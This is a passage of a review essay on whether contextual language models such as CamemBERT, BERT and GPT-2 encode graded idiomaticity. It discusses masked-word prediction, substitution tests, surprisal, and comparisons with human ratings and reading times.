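# Whether contextual language models represent degrees of idiomaticity

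## What degrees of idiomaticity are, and how language models represent words

The English phrases "research project", "grandfather clock" and "gravy train" each put one noun in front of another, but they differ in how much of their meaning comes from their words. A research project is a project that consists of research. A grandfather clock is a tall, free-standing clock, but it doesn't involve a grandfather. A gravy train is an easy way of making money and involves neither gravy nor a train. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) uses the three as examples of compositional, partly compositional and idiomatic noun compounds, which are phrases that function as nouns.

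Linguists call a conventional phrase an idiom when its meaning is not the regular combination of its words' meanings. Phrases depart from that regular combination by different amounts, so idiomaticity looks like a matter of degree. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, and in doing so it comes to represent each word as a list of numbers. If those numbers carry information about degrees of idiomaticity, a researcher should be able to read from them that "grandfather clock" is more idiomatic than a literal phrase but less idiomatic than "gravy train". A model might instead represent only that certain words often occur together, which would distinguish "gravy train" from ordinary phrases without placing it on a scale. Either kind of model would treat idioms differently from ordinary phrases, so finding a difference does not show that a model represents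 degrees of idiomaticity.

### Meaning, motivation and wording

Idiomaticity refers to several properties that do not always occur together. The broadest is compositionality, which Baldwin and Kim (2010), in *Multiword Expressions*, treat as the degree to which the parts of a phrase predict the whole. A highly idiomatic phrase therefore has low compositionality. They distinguish five kinds of idiomaticity. "Ad hoc" is lexically idiomatic because neither word exists on its own in English, and "by and large" is syntactically idiomatic because it joins a preposition to an adjective. "All aboard" is pragmatically idiomatic because it belongs to one particular situation. "Middle of the road" is semantically idiomatic because neither "middle" nor "road" predicts political moderation. Statistical idiomaticity depends on frequency alone, and occurs when words appear together markedly more often than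 their separate frequencies or the alternative phrasings would suggest.

"Research project" and "gravy train" differ in semantic idiomaticity, but semantic and statistical idiomaticity overlap. Of the eleven expressions Baldwin and Kim classify, seven are semantically idiomatic, and six of those seven are also statistically idiomatic. The examples are hand-picked, but they illustrate the problem that a model could identify many semantically idiomatic expressions from frequencies alone.

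Decomposability is narrower than compositionality. An idiom is decomposable if its figurative meaning can be divided among its words. *Idioms* (Nunberg, Sag and Wasow, 1994) distinguishes phrases like "pull strings", whose parts each carry some of the meaning, from phrases like "kick the bucket", whose parts do not. Sailer (2024), in a handbook chapter also titled *Idioms*, explains that in "pull strings", "pull" means exploit and "strings" means connections. Being decomposable does not make an idiom predictable. Someone who knows "spill" and "beans" but has never met "spill the beans" could not work out that it means revealing a secret. They could match "spill" with "reveal" and "beans" with "secret" only after learning what the idiom means, and Baldwin and Kim point out that those senses are not readily available outside it.

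Decomposability also has degrees. *Unsupervised Type and Token Identification of Idiomatic Expressions* (Fazly, Cook and Stevenson, 2009) ranks "shoot the breeze" (to chat idly) as highly idiomatic, "spill the beans" as less idiomatic, and "pop the question" as less idiomatic still, because "question" refers fairly directly to a marriage proposal.

Transparency concerns motivation, or whether a speaker can see why the phrase has its meaning. Sailer's example is "saw logs", to snore. Neither "saw" nor "logs" corresponds to a part of that meaning, so the idiom is not decomposable, but some speakers find it transparent because snoring sounds like sawing. In practice, the two notions are hard to separate. Flor, Liu and Feldman (2025), in *A Survey of Idiom Datasets for Psycholinguistic and Computational Research*, note that people's ratings of transparency and compositionality often correlate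 highly.

Lexical fixedness is about wording. A phrase is lexically fixed if it resists having its words replaced by synonyms: "shoot the wind" does not mean to chat, and "spill the peas" has only a literal reading. Fazly and colleagues turned this into a number for pairs of a verb and its object. They take a pair such as "spill" and "bean", use an automatic thesaurus to generate variants ("pour bean", "spill corn", "spill rice"), and compute for each pair its pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

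PMI(v, n) = log [ P(v, n) / (P(v) · P(n)) ]

The fixedness of the original pair is then its distance from the average PMI of the variants, in units of the standard deviation s:

Fixedness(v, n) = (PMI(v, n) − average PMI) / s

This calculation does not use the idiom's meaning. It works as a cue to idiomaticity because idioms tend to be fixed, and because decomposable idioms often allow more substitution than other idioms. Fazly and colleagues add, however, that decomposability is neither necessary nor sufficient for flexibility.

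Many phrases have a fixed form but a clear meaning. English speakers prefer "salt and pepper" to "pepper and salt", and say "many thanks" but not "several thanks", though both phrases are easy to understand from their words. If judged only by counts, such phrases would look like idioms. In *Characterizing Idioms*, Socolof, Cheung and colleagues found a similar separation within idioms. They measured how unusual the meanings of an idiom's words are, and how far those meanings depend on the presence of the other words. Idioms score as expected on both measures, but the two do not correlate. Experts in Russian linguistics reached a compatible result by hand. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Idiomaticity Based on Experts' Criteria in Theoretical Linguistics*, Mikhalkova, Vishnyakova and colleagues (2026) scored 286 expressions on sixteen criteria. The highest possible total was fifteen, and no expression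 scored above twelve. Researchers who test for "idiomaticity" therefore have to specify which property they are grading.

### Classes and ratings

One way to grade idiomaticity, taken from lexicography, is to sort idioms by how many of their words' meanings are part of the meaning of the whole. The linguist Igor Mel’čuk uses this scheme in *Phraseology in the Language, in the Dictionary, and in the Computer*, and Liu and Lareau (2024) adopt it for French in *Assessing BERT’s sensitivity to idiomaticity*.

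| Class | Word meanings that the whole includes | French example | English example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak idiom | All of them, plus something extra | *étoile de mer* ("star of sea"), starfish | "barbed wire" |
| Semi-idiom | Some but not all, plus something extra | *fruit de mer* ("fruit of sea"), seafood | "private eye" |
| Strong idiom | None | *noyer le poisson* ("drown the fish"), to obfuscate things | "bone of contention" |

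A weak idiom differs from an ordinary phrase because its meaning includes "something extra" that its words don't supply. A "sea star" is a star-shaped animal that lives in the sea, but neither "sea" nor "star" means an animal. Mel’čuk calls this extra element the semantic pivot, the part of the meaning that the rest describes. In "barbed wire", the pivot is an artefact for making obstacles, and the rest of the meaning is that it is made of wire and barbs. In a collocation such as "heavy accent", the pivot is the meaning of one of the phrase's own words, "accent".

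For Mel’čuk, all three classes are non-compositional, because compositionality is all or nothing. The classes differ in transparency, which here means how much of the words' meanings the whole expression's meaning includes. Sailer uses the term differently, for whether a speaker can see why the expression means what it does. Computational researchers mostly treat compositionality itself as a matter of degree.

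Researchers usually measure degrees of idiomaticity by asking people. In the procedure described in *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia, Vieira and colleagues, 2021), raters read a noun compound in real sentences and judge how literally its words contribute to its meaning. They answer questions such as "Is climate change truly/literally a change in climate?" on a scale from 0 (idiomatic) to 5 (compositional), and the compound's score is the average of their answers. For He and colleagues' dataset of 280 English compounds, experts chose compounds for each of three classes and crowd workers then rated them. The average score was 0.95 for the idiomatic class, 2.34 for the partly compositional class and 4.13 for the compositional class. For 180 Portuguese compounds, the averages were closer together, at 1.52, 2.46 and 3.61. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based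 Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde) reports scores of 1.9 for "fairy tale" and 4.7 for "birth rate", with raters disagreeing much more about "fairy tale".

The scale varies between datasets. *Geometry of Compositionality* (2016) uses ratings from 0 to 5 for 90 English noun compounds, ratings from 1 to 7 for 246 German noun compounds, and yes-or-no judgments for the parts of 160 English verb-particle combinations.

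Mel’čuk's classes and the ratings measure slightly different things. The three classes cover only idioms, while the rating scale also covers phrases that are not idioms, such as "research project". The two could also order phrases differently. A rater would probably say that a starfish is not literally a star, which would lower the score, but the French term *étoile de mer* belongs to the class whose idioms keep the most of their words' meanings.

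Ratings also differ in whether they apply to a phrase in general (type-level) or to one occurrence of it (token-level). Psychologists mostly collect type-level ratings, as Flor and colleagues observe, while computational datasets often label tokens. The choice may matter little for noun compounds. In *Assessing the representations of idiomaticity in vector models*, Garcia, Vieira and colleagues collected 8,725 token-level judgements for English and 5,091 for Portuguese, and these correlated strongly with the type-level scores. The three sentences for each compound all used it in the same sense, which makes the correlation less surprising.

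Rating how idiomatic a phrase is differs from deciding whether one use of it is literal or figurative. "Hold fire" is figurative in "The army held their fire" but literal in "The worshippers held the fire up to the idol". Telling such uses apart matters in practice because many idioms are also used literally. Of 60 idioms that Fazly and colleagues examined, close to half also had a clear literal meaning, and about 40 per cent of the uses of those idioms were literal. But a model could classify every such sentence correctly without containing any information about whether "hold fire" is more or less idiomatic than "shoot the breeze".

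### From words to vectors

Language models represent a word as a list of numbers called a vector. Static models such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one vector for all its uses, so "train" has the same vector in "gravy train" and in "freight train". If such a model stores "gold mine" as a unit, one vector has to cover both a literal mine and a lucrative business. Contextual models, such as BERT, GPT-3 and Llama, compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, so the two senses of "gold mine" can have different vectors.

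Most contextual models are transformers, which split a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass the tokens' vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares a token with the others, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to mix their information into the token's vector. In "he is a wet blanket", the vector for "blanket" can take in information from "wet" and "he", which might be how it comes to represent a tiresome person. According to the survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde, a word's general meaning is easier to recover from lower layers, while higher layers encode its sense in the sentence. Studies that use vectors from different layers of the same model can therefore get different results.

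A phrase has several tokens, so researchers usually average the tokens' vectors to get one vector for the whole phrase, called a pooled vector. Garcia and colleagues do this with "wet blanket", which their version of BERT splits into "wet", "blank" and "et". In a made-up example that treats "blanket" as one token, if the vector for "wet" were (4, 0) and the vector for "blanket" were (0, 2), the pooled vector would be (2, 1). In a static model, the average can only contain information from the separate words. In a contextual model, each token's vector may already contain part of the idiomatic meaning, so the average may too.

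To compare two vectors, researchers use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The invented vector for "wet blanket" has a cosine of 0.89 with "wet" and 0.45 with "blanket". In real GloVe vectors, Garcia and colleagues found a cosine of 0.80 between "ghost town" and "abandoned town" but only 0.21 between "wet blanket" and "loser". Both pairs are paraphrases, but only the first shares a word. Cosines from contextual models need more careful interpretation because the vectors occupy a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated phrases can have high cosines.

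In a substitution test, a researcher replaces a phrase in a sentence and measures how much the vector changes, usually with cosines. Replacing "grey matter" with "brain" should change it little, while replacing it with "silvery material" should change it a lot. Another method is the probing classifier, a small program that learns to predict a property, such as literal or figurative use, from the vectors.

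Masked-word prediction does not require phrase vectors. The researcher hides a word and records the probability that the model gives to the original. Liu and Lareau did this with CamemBERT, a French model of the BERT type. When they hid *pomme* ("apple") in a sentence listing desserts, where it is a simple lexeme (a single-word vocabulary item), the model gave it a probability of 0.10. When they hid it in *pomme de terre* ("apple of ground", potato), the probability was 0.99. Few other words fit before *de terre*, so the model could give *pomme* a high probability regardless of what it represents about potatoes.

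To check model scores against human ratings, researchers mostly use Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank "gravy train", "grandfather clock" and "research project" from most to least idiomatic, and a model swaps the last two. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.5.

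Effect size measures how large a difference is, which matters because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with thousands of tokens. A common measure is η² (eta squared), roughly the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership. In Liu and Lareau's experiment, the scores for words inside idioms and for simple lexemes differed with an η² of 0.15. The scores for words in weak, semi- and strong idioms also differed at p < 0.01, but the difference was very small, with an η² below 0.01.

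### Four views and three questions

Researchers using these tools disagree. Some hold that models represent fixed wording but not degree of idiomaticity. Others hold that a phrase's vector stays close to the vectors of its component words, so "gravy train" stays close to "gravy" and "train". There is evidence against both views that the graded information is present and the usual tests miss it. Others partly blame the human ratings, which may be too unstable to compare models against.

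Which of these is right depends largely on whether models retrieve an idiom's meaning as a stored unit or compose it from the words, whether further training can make phrase vectors less dependent on those words, and whether larger conversational models are sensitive to degrees of idiomaticity. Most of these experiments did not include such models.

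## The view that models register fixed wording but not degree of idiomaticity

Earlier work had suggested that BERT-type models treat idioms differently from other language, for instance by giving less attention to the words inside them. Liu and Lareau tested directly whether one such model, CamemBERT, also treats weak, semi- and strong idioms differently from one another. They concluded that it does not, and that it is more sensitive to an idiom's fixed wording than to how much the words contribute to the idiom's meaning.

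### Hiding one word at a time

The data came from the French Lexical Network, a database that lexicographers built by hand. Each entry is either an idiom or a simple lexeme with one particular meaning, and each idiom is labeled with one of Mel’čuk's three classes. The database supplied 22,551 simple lexemes and 3,127 idioms (592 weak idioms, 589 semi-idioms and 1,946 strong idioms). It also supplied 47,395 example sentences, which the lexicographers had picked from corpora to show how people use each entry.

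Liu and Lareau hid one token at a time and had CamemBERT fill the gap. For a three-word idiom, the model received the sentence three times, with a different word missing each time. This produced 59,092 tests, 45,563 on simple lexemes and 13,529 on words inside idioms. For each test, they recorded the probability that CamemBERT gave to the right word and whether that word ranked first among its candidates. If the model's vocabulary split a word into pieces, they multiplied the probabilities of the pieces. They gave the model no further training, in order to test what it had already learned about idioms.

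Comparing *pomme* ("apple") with *pomme de terre* ("potato") shows what the test detects. In the dessert sentence, *pommes* scored only 0.10. The model ranked another word first, and pears or figs would have fitted just as well. In *pomme de terre*, the words *pomme*, *de* and *terre* each scored 0.99 when Liu and Lareau hid them.

Liu and Lareau expected CamemBERT to predict words inside idioms better than simple lexemes, because an idiom constrains its words more tightly. They also expected its predictions to improve with the degree of idiomaticity, from weak idioms to strong ones.

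The results supported only the expectation about idioms and simple lexemes. CamemBERT ranked the right word first for 25% of simple-lexeme tokens, compared with 62% of tokens in weak idioms, 58% in semi-idioms and 62% in strong idioms. The probabilities followed the same pattern, with three-quarters of simple-lexeme tokens scoring below 0.2 and more than 40% of idiom tokens scoring above 0.8. The effect size (η²) was 0.15 between idioms and simple lexemes but below 0.01 among the three classes of idiom.

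The rank correlations are consistent with this view. Liu and Lareau found a Spearman's ρ of 0.36 between a token's probability and its status as simple lexeme or idiom. When they put the tokens on a four-step scale of simple lexeme, weak idiom, semi-idiom and strong idiom, ρ was again 0.36. But among the three classes of idiom alone, ρ was 0.02, so practically all of the four-step correlation came from the difference between simple lexemes and idioms. The correlation in any study that puts literal language and idioms on one scale can be misread as evidence that the model tracks degree, because a model that only separates the two groups will still produce a respectable correlation.

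Among the words CamemBERT predicted correctly, its confidence tended to rise with idiomaticity and was highest for strong idioms. This was the one faint sign of a gradient, and the differences were too small to change Liu and Lareau's conclusion.

### Function words and length

Even the gap between idioms and simple lexemes is partly due to function words, not idiomaticity alone. Idioms, like other French phrases, contain many function words such as *de* and *le*. These are easier to predict because a language has few of them. CamemBERT correctly predicted 82% of all function words but only 28% of content words (mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives). Function words made up 28.6% of the tokens in idioms but only 0.5% of the simple lexemes.

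Liu and Lareau therefore split the results by type of word. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the right word came first.

| | Simple lexemes | Weak idioms | Semi-idioms | Strong idioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words | 24 | 55 | 48 | 49 |
| Function words | 50 | 86 | 83 | 81 |
| All tokens | 25 | 62 | 58 | 62 |

The mix of word types explains only about 6 of the 36 percentage points that separate idioms from simple lexemes. If CamemBERT had predicted the words in idioms no better than simple lexemes of the same type, it would have got 24% of the content words and 50% of the function words right. Since 28.6% of the words in idioms were function words, its overall success rate on idioms would have been about 31%, compared with the actual rate of about 61%.

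Liu and Lareau put more weight on this confound. After they separated content words from function words, the correlations with idiomaticity were negligible, with Cramér's V (a measure of association between categories, from 0 to 1) falling from 0.3 to 0.2. They concluded that the different proportions of function words explain the idiom advantage "at least partly". That is fair, but CamemBERT still predicted content words about twice as well inside idioms as outside them. The comparison for function words is less reliable, because they made up only 0.5% of the simple-lexeme tokens, or about 230 words. Most of those were pronouns and conjunctions, whereas most function words in idioms were prepositions.

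Splitting the words by type also makes the expected gradient look less likely. Weak and strong idioms both score 62% overall, but weak idioms score higher within each type, by 55% to 49% for content words and 86% to 81% for function words. Strong idioms seem to match weak ones overall only because they contain more of the easy words. Articles, for example, made up 15% of the function words in strong idioms but 2% in weak ones. (The columns do not add up exactly because the split leaves out a small share of tokens that had no part-of-speech label.) The difference is slight, with a Cramér's V of 0.05 across the three classes, but it goes against the prediction that strong idioms would be easiest.

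Length is the other confound, because a five-word idiom with one word missing leaves four words as clues, while a two-word idiom leaves only one. Liu and Lareau found a correlation of 0.36 between the length of an entry and the probability of the right word. But every simple lexeme has a length of one, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between simple lexemes and idioms, and they give no figure for idioms alone. The success rate still generally rose with length up to seven tokens, a range that covers 99% of the idioms.

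Length cannot easily explain why strong idioms did no better than weak ones. Strong idioms were if anything longer, which should have made their words easier to predict. Only 59% of them had two or three tokens, compared with 91% of weak idioms, although Liu and Lareau found no statistically significant relation between class and length. Strong idioms also had a greater share of function words, which should have helped too. Correcting for either difference would make strong idioms look harder to predict.

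### Lexical and semantic idiomaticity

Liu and Lareau explain the pattern by separating two kinds of idiomaticity. Lexical idiomaticity is their term for fixed wording, while semantic idiomaticity depends on how much the words contribute to the meaning of the whole. *Faire la tête* ("make the head", to sulk) has both, since a speaker can't replace *tête* with another word and sulking has little to do with making or with heads. All three classes of idiom have fixed wording, but they differ in semantic idiomaticity. A model sensitive only to fixed wording would separate idioms from simple lexemes but treat the three classes alike, which is roughly what CamemBERT did.

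The explanation fits the data, but a model with a perfect grasp of semantic idiomaticity might have produced the same data. Masked-word prediction measures how tightly the surrounding words constrain the missing one, and a weak idiom can constrain its words as tightly as a strong one. *Étoile de mer* (starfish) keeps the meanings of "star" and "sea", but nobody calls the animal an *étoile d'océan*. Someone who knew exactly how much each word contributes to the meaning of *étoile de mer* and of *noyer le poisson* ("drown the fish", to obfuscate) would fill the gaps in both without hesitation. *Pomme de terre* is a weak idiom in this dataset, and each of its words scored 0.99, which left hardly any room for a strong idiom to score higher.

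The prediction that strong idioms would be easiest depends on opaque idioms being more fixed than transparent ones. One reason to think they are is Fazly and colleagues' point that decomposable idioms often allow more substitution. If speakers vary the wording of such idioms, a model should be less certain about any given word. But opacity could also make words harder to predict, because a word that keeps its ordinary meaning tends to fit the topic of the sentence. In a passage about rock pools, both the idiom and the topic make *mer* likely, whereas in a passage about a politician dodging questions, only the idiom makes *poisson* likely. The small lead of weak idioms among content words is consistent with this second effect, though the two effects could also cancel out.

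Psychologists have measured the same relationship in people by asking volunteers to complete an idiom with the first word that comes to mind. For *Psycholinguistic and affective norms for 1,252 Spanish idiomatic expressions* (2021), Gavilán, Haro and colleagues had about 20 students complete each idiom and about 24 others judge whether it was decomposable. Some endings were easy to guess. *Verse de higos a* ("to meet from figs to") practically has to end in *brevas*, an early kind of fig, and the full idiom means to meet very rarely. *Hacerse el* ("to make oneself the") has several idiomatic endings, including *sueco* ("Swede", to pretend not to understand), *tonto* (to play dumb) and *muerto* (to play dead).

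Gavilán and colleagues found a correlation of −0.08 between predictability and decomposability across all 1,252 idioms, after controlling for the other variables. Less decomposable idioms were more predictable, as Liu and Lareau expected, but only very slightly. Predictability correlated much more strongly with length in words (0.54) and with familiarity (0.26). Because the sample contained only idioms, single words could not have inflated the correlation with length, as they may have in the CamemBERT study.

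The relation between decomposability and predictability differs in direction across languages. Gavilán and colleagues note that their result contradicts norms for 350 Chinese idioms and those in *Norms and comprehension times for 305 French idiomatic expressions* (Bonin, Méot and Bugaiska, 2013), both of which found that more decomposable idioms were more predictable. If native French speakers find transparent idioms slightly easier to complete, a French model that completed opaque ones more easily would be behaving less like a person. CamemBERT's similar results across the three classes are therefore weak evidence that it lacks information about degree of idiomaticity.

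No one seems to have published a repetition of Liu and Lareau's experiment in another language or with a newer model. The closest is an English study by Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, which used several versions of BERT and ModernBERT, a rebuilt version of BERT with updated training. They hid the last word of each idiom, recorded the log-probability the model gave it, and compared this with a measure of decomposability calculated from the model's own vectors.

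To get that measure, they took a sentence with an idiom, such as "How have you weathered the storm?", and a paraphrase in which a plain gloss replaced the idiom. They compared the pooled vectors of the two sentences, hid each word of the idiom in turn, and noted how far the similarity changed:

Δ(word) = | similarity with the whole idiom − similarity with that word hidden |

The idea is that removing a word that contributes to the figurative meaning should make a difference. Adding up the changes for all the words gives a score for the idiom.

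Mi and colleagues found a partial correlation between predictability and decomposability of 0.050 in the model data and −0.085 in human data for 90 English idioms. Neither was significant. The predictability of the last word did correlate with the idiom's frequency in the model data (0.262), and frequency was related to decomposability. In English, then, the last word of an opaque idiom does not seem easier for either people or these models to predict once frequency is controlled for.

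The human half of this finding is more convincing than the model half because the model-based measure of decomposability is unreliable. Its highest correlation with human ratings, with BERT-large, was only 0.24. In their worked example, Mi and colleagues describe "rule of thumb" as less decomposable than "food for thought", but the measure gives them scores of 0.21 and 0.03, the reverse of the expected order. A measure this noisy could miss a real relationship with predictability.

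A better test of semantic idiomaticity would depend on what the words mean. The conventionality measure in Socolof and colleagues' *Characterizing Idioms* comes closer. They averaged BERT's vectors for a word such as "rock" across sentences without the idiom, then measured how far its vector in "rock the boat" was from that average. Words with vectors closer to their averages also got higher literalness ratings from 140 English speakers. The ratings covered literal phrases as well as 21 idioms and similar expressions, so the relationship may partly reflect the difference between the two groups, as may the ρ of 0.36 on Liu and Lareau's four-step scale. Still, the result is a reason not to infer from a model's word predictions that its vectors contain no information about degree. Tests of the vectors have also produced negative results. In substitution tests on noun compounds, for instance,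 He and colleagues found that models relied on superficial clues from the words.

### Comparing idioms with literal phrases

Even the finding that CamemBERT predicts idioms better than simple lexemes depends on the comparison. Each word of an idiom has the rest of the idiom beside it, while the neighbours of a simple lexeme are not part of the same unit. Words in many literal phrases could have the same advantage. A model can probably predict a hidden "pepper" in "salt and pepper" easily, although the phrase means just what its words mean. To show that idioms are special, a study has to compare them with other phrases.

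In *Characterizing Idioms*, Socolof and colleagues compared 207 English expressions from linguists' lists of idioms with matched phrases. For "sour grapes", for example, they used sentences in which another adjective modified "grapes". They used XLNet, a transformer, to calculate a version of pointwise mutual information that also works for phrases of more than two words. The listed expressions scored 2.25 bits higher than the matched phrases, so the association between their words was nearly five times as strong. This suggests that idioms have an advantage even over closely matched phrases, at least in XLNet.

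But ordinary expressions such as "rise and fall", "back and forth" and "more or less" also scored high for association, while BERT's vectors for their words stayed close to normal. "Cold feet" and "hard sell" showed the reverse, with unusual word meanings and weaker associations. Across all the phrases, conventionality and association were practically uncorrelated (−0.037). This supports Liu and Lareau's distinction between lexical and semantic idiomaticity more directly than their own experiment does, because Socolof and colleagues measured the two separately. It also means that a model's confidence about the words of a phrase is a poor indicator of how idiomatic the phrase's meaning is.

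*The Idiom Processing Advantage is Explained By Surprisal* (Socolof, O'Donnell and Wagner, 2025) measures the advantage in a more capable model, GPT-3. It compares 17 verb-object idioms, such as "strike a chord", with literal sentences that share either the verb ("struck the town") or the noun ("played a chord"). The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, so a predictable word has low surprisal. Nouns averaged 2.94 bits in idioms and 6.28 bits in literal phrases, which corresponds to a roughly tenfold difference in probability. Verbs, by contrast, were slightly more surprising in idioms (6.47 bits against 5.93). That makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, since "struck" can help to predict "chord" but not the other way round.

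In the same study, 75 people read the sentences word by word. They read idioms faster than literal phrases, and surprisal accounted for the difference, while BERT's conventionality scores had no significant effect. In a second experiment, 90 people read the sentences aloud, and conventionality had a small effect on how long they spent on the verb. In silent reading, at least, an idiom's predictability seems to matter more than how far its words depart from their usual meanings.

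Idioms could also be predictable because people use many of them often, and neither "struck the town" nor Liu and Lareau's simple lexemes control for frequency. A model trained on thousands of instances of "struck a chord" would predict "chord" well even if the phrase were literal. Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2023), in *Are Frequent Phrases Directly Retrieved like Idioms?*, separated frequency from idiomaticity by matching each of 48 idioms with two literal phrases that used the same verb. They matched "spill the beans", for example, with "spill the milk", which is common, and "spill the rice", which is not. The common literal phrase was about as frequent as the idiom in a corpus of 21.9 billion words, and its noun was at least about as strongly associated with the verb as the idiom's noun was. The three nouns were similar in length and frequency.

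In the first experiment, 90 English speakers from the United States and Canada read a sentence of context and then a target sentence one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal the next word. In one triplet, Finn "kicked the habit" (an idiom), "kicked the ball" (a frequent literal phrase) or "kicked the sister of his best friend" (an infrequent phrase). People spent about as long on the noun in idioms as in frequent literal phrases (p = 0.85), and slightly longer on the noun in infrequent phrases. Idioms therefore had no measurable advantage in reading time beyond that of being common.

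Rambelli and colleagues then ran the same sentences through eight language models. The table shows the median surprisal of the noun. TinyLSTM and GRNN are recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence strictly in order.

| Model | Idiom | Frequent literal phrase | Infrequent literal phrase | Idioms against frequent phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.36 | 6.43 | 12.7 | No significant difference |
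| GPT-2 medium | 4.59 | 6.66 | 12.2 | Idioms more predictable |
| GPT-2 large | 3.96 | 6.71 | 12.4 | Idioms more predictable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.41 | 4.46 | 8.00 | Idioms more predictable |
| BERT-base | 21.6 | 20.1 | 21.5 | No significant difference |
| T5-base | 18.5 | 17.1 | 20.1 | No significant difference |
| TinyLSTM | 11.8 | 11.7 | 14.1 | No significant difference |
| GRNN | 12.0 | 9.60 | 14.2 | Idioms less predictable |

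GPT-2 small and TinyLSTM had similar surprisal for idioms and frequent phrases and much higher surprisal for infrequent phrases, which matches the pattern in human reading times. The match holds only on average, because no model's surprisal correlated with reading times across individual items. Most of GPT-2 small's apparent knowledge of idioms could be knowledge of common word sequences. The same may be true of CamemBERT, since Liu and Lareau did not control for frequency, which they list as a factor still to be examined.

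The results for the three larger versions of GPT-2 are harder to explain by frequency alone. Idioms were more predictable for these models than equally common literal phrases, as one would expect if the models had learned that "spill the beans" is a set expression. Rambelli and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that larger models predict some words better than people do because they are trained on many more word sequences than any person encounters. Removing the sentence of context made the nouns less predictable for GPT-2 but left the order of the three conditions unchanged, so the advantage seems to come from the phrase itself. This is the best evidence here that a model registers fixed wording as something more than frequent wording. It doesn't show whether models register degrees of idiomaticity, because Rambelli and colleagues treated their 48 idioms as a single group.

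BERT-base was the exception. It showed no difference among idioms, frequent phrases and infrequent phrases, whereas CamemBERT, a model of the same type, separated idioms sharply from simple lexemes. Rambelli and colleagues suggest that BERT's predictions depend little on the preceding context. But BERT's median surprisal was above 20, which means it typically gave the right noun a probability of less than one in a million, even after "kicked the" and with the rest of the sentence visible. CamemBERT's scores were frequently above 0.8, and the gap is so large that the scoring procedure may be at fault. Running CamemBERT on French idioms and on literal phrases of equal frequency would show whether its advantage on idioms comes from their fixed wording or only from how common they are.

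## The view that phrase vectors follow the component words

Substitution tests measure meaning more directly than word prediction does. Garcia and colleagues ran one on five models in 2021. A later study by He and colleagues, including all five members of the 2021 team, added more substitutions, more models and two new measures. Both teams concluded that the vector for a noun compound depends mainly on its component words, even in contextual models. On this view, BERT represents "grey matter" much as it would represent any grey material.

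### Four substitutions

Garcia and colleagues built 9,220 sentences around the 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds that people had rated for compositionality. A later study by He and colleagues expanded the set to 32,200 sentences, 70 for each compound. Every compound appears in five contexts, and each context has one original version and thirteen versions with a replacement. Three of the contexts are natural sentences from corpora. The other two are neutral frames such as "This is an eager beaver", which give no clue to the meaning. If a model uses context to work out what a compound means, it should do better on the natural sentences.

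In one of the natural sentences, "John Paul II was an effective front man for the catholic church," He et al. replaced "front man" in four ways. The true synonym, "representative", comes from the paraphrases that annotators gave most often. "Forepart woman" replaces each word separately with a dictionary synonym. "Man" and "front" each keep one component. "Battlefront serviceman" is meant to be a random phrase of similar frequency, but it is an unlucky choice because it contains both "front" and "man".

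A model that represented the meaning of "front man" would produce nearly the same vector for "representative" and clearly different vectors for the other replacements. For a compositional compound such as "economic aid", it should also produce a similar vector for "aid" alone or for a word-by-word version such as "budgetary assistance". He and colleagues used these expectations to predict how each similarity should correlate with the human ratings. The table compares their predictions with those expected for a model that only combined the separate meanings of the words.

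| Replacement | If the vector follows the phrase's meaning | If the vector follows the words |
|---|---|---|
| True synonym | High similarity for all compounds, no correlation with compositionality | Similarity rises with compositionality |
| Synonyms of each word | Similarity rises with compositionality | High similarity for all compounds, little correlation |
| One component | Similarity rises somewhat with compositionality | High similarity for all compounds, little correlation |
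| Random phrase | Low similarity for all compounds, no correlation | Low similarity for all compounds, no correlation |

Averaging the vectors for "economic" and "aid" gives roughly the right result, close to "financial assistance". Averaging those for "grey" and "matter" gives a result close to "silvery material" and far from "brain". Static models can only combine word vectors in this way, so Garcia and colleagues use GloVe as a no-context baseline. A contextual model that has learned idiomatic meanings should produce a different pattern.

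### Shared words and crowded vectors

When whole sentences are compared, almost any replacement appears to preserve the meaning. The English natural sentences average 23.4 words, so a sentence and its altered version share more than 91% of their words. With BERT, the average cosine between the two sentences was 0.988 when a compound was replaced with its true synonym and 0.979 when it was replaced with a random phrase. Longer sentences also tended to have higher cosines. For random phrases in English, He and colleagues found correlations between cosine and sentence length of 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the model.

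Both teams therefore also compared the phrases alone. They ran the whole sentence through the model but averaged only the vectors for the tokens of the compound or its replacement. The figures below come from that comparison, except those explicitly described as being for sentences.

Vectors in contextual models remain crowded together even when the phrases alone are compared. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which randomly chosen words have an average cosine of 0.99. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word would then mean that context had changed the word's vector a great deal, since the two occurrences would be less similar than random words are on average. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average for random words from each score.

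A few dimensions can cause much of this crowding. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) shows that a small set of "rogue" dimensions dominates the cosine between any two tokens. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but it would be 0 without the first number, the only one they share. The average cosine of random pairs is also an imperfect measure of crowding. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that it depends heavily on the mean of the vectors, so subtracting the mean from every vector makes the space look evenly filled whatever its real shape. A high average is still a good reason to distrust raw cosines.

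He and colleagues proposed two measures that compare each similarity with another from the same model. Affinity is the difference between two similarities, and it shows which of two replacements lies closer to the compound:

Affinity(A, B | compound) = sim(A, compound) − sim(B, compound)

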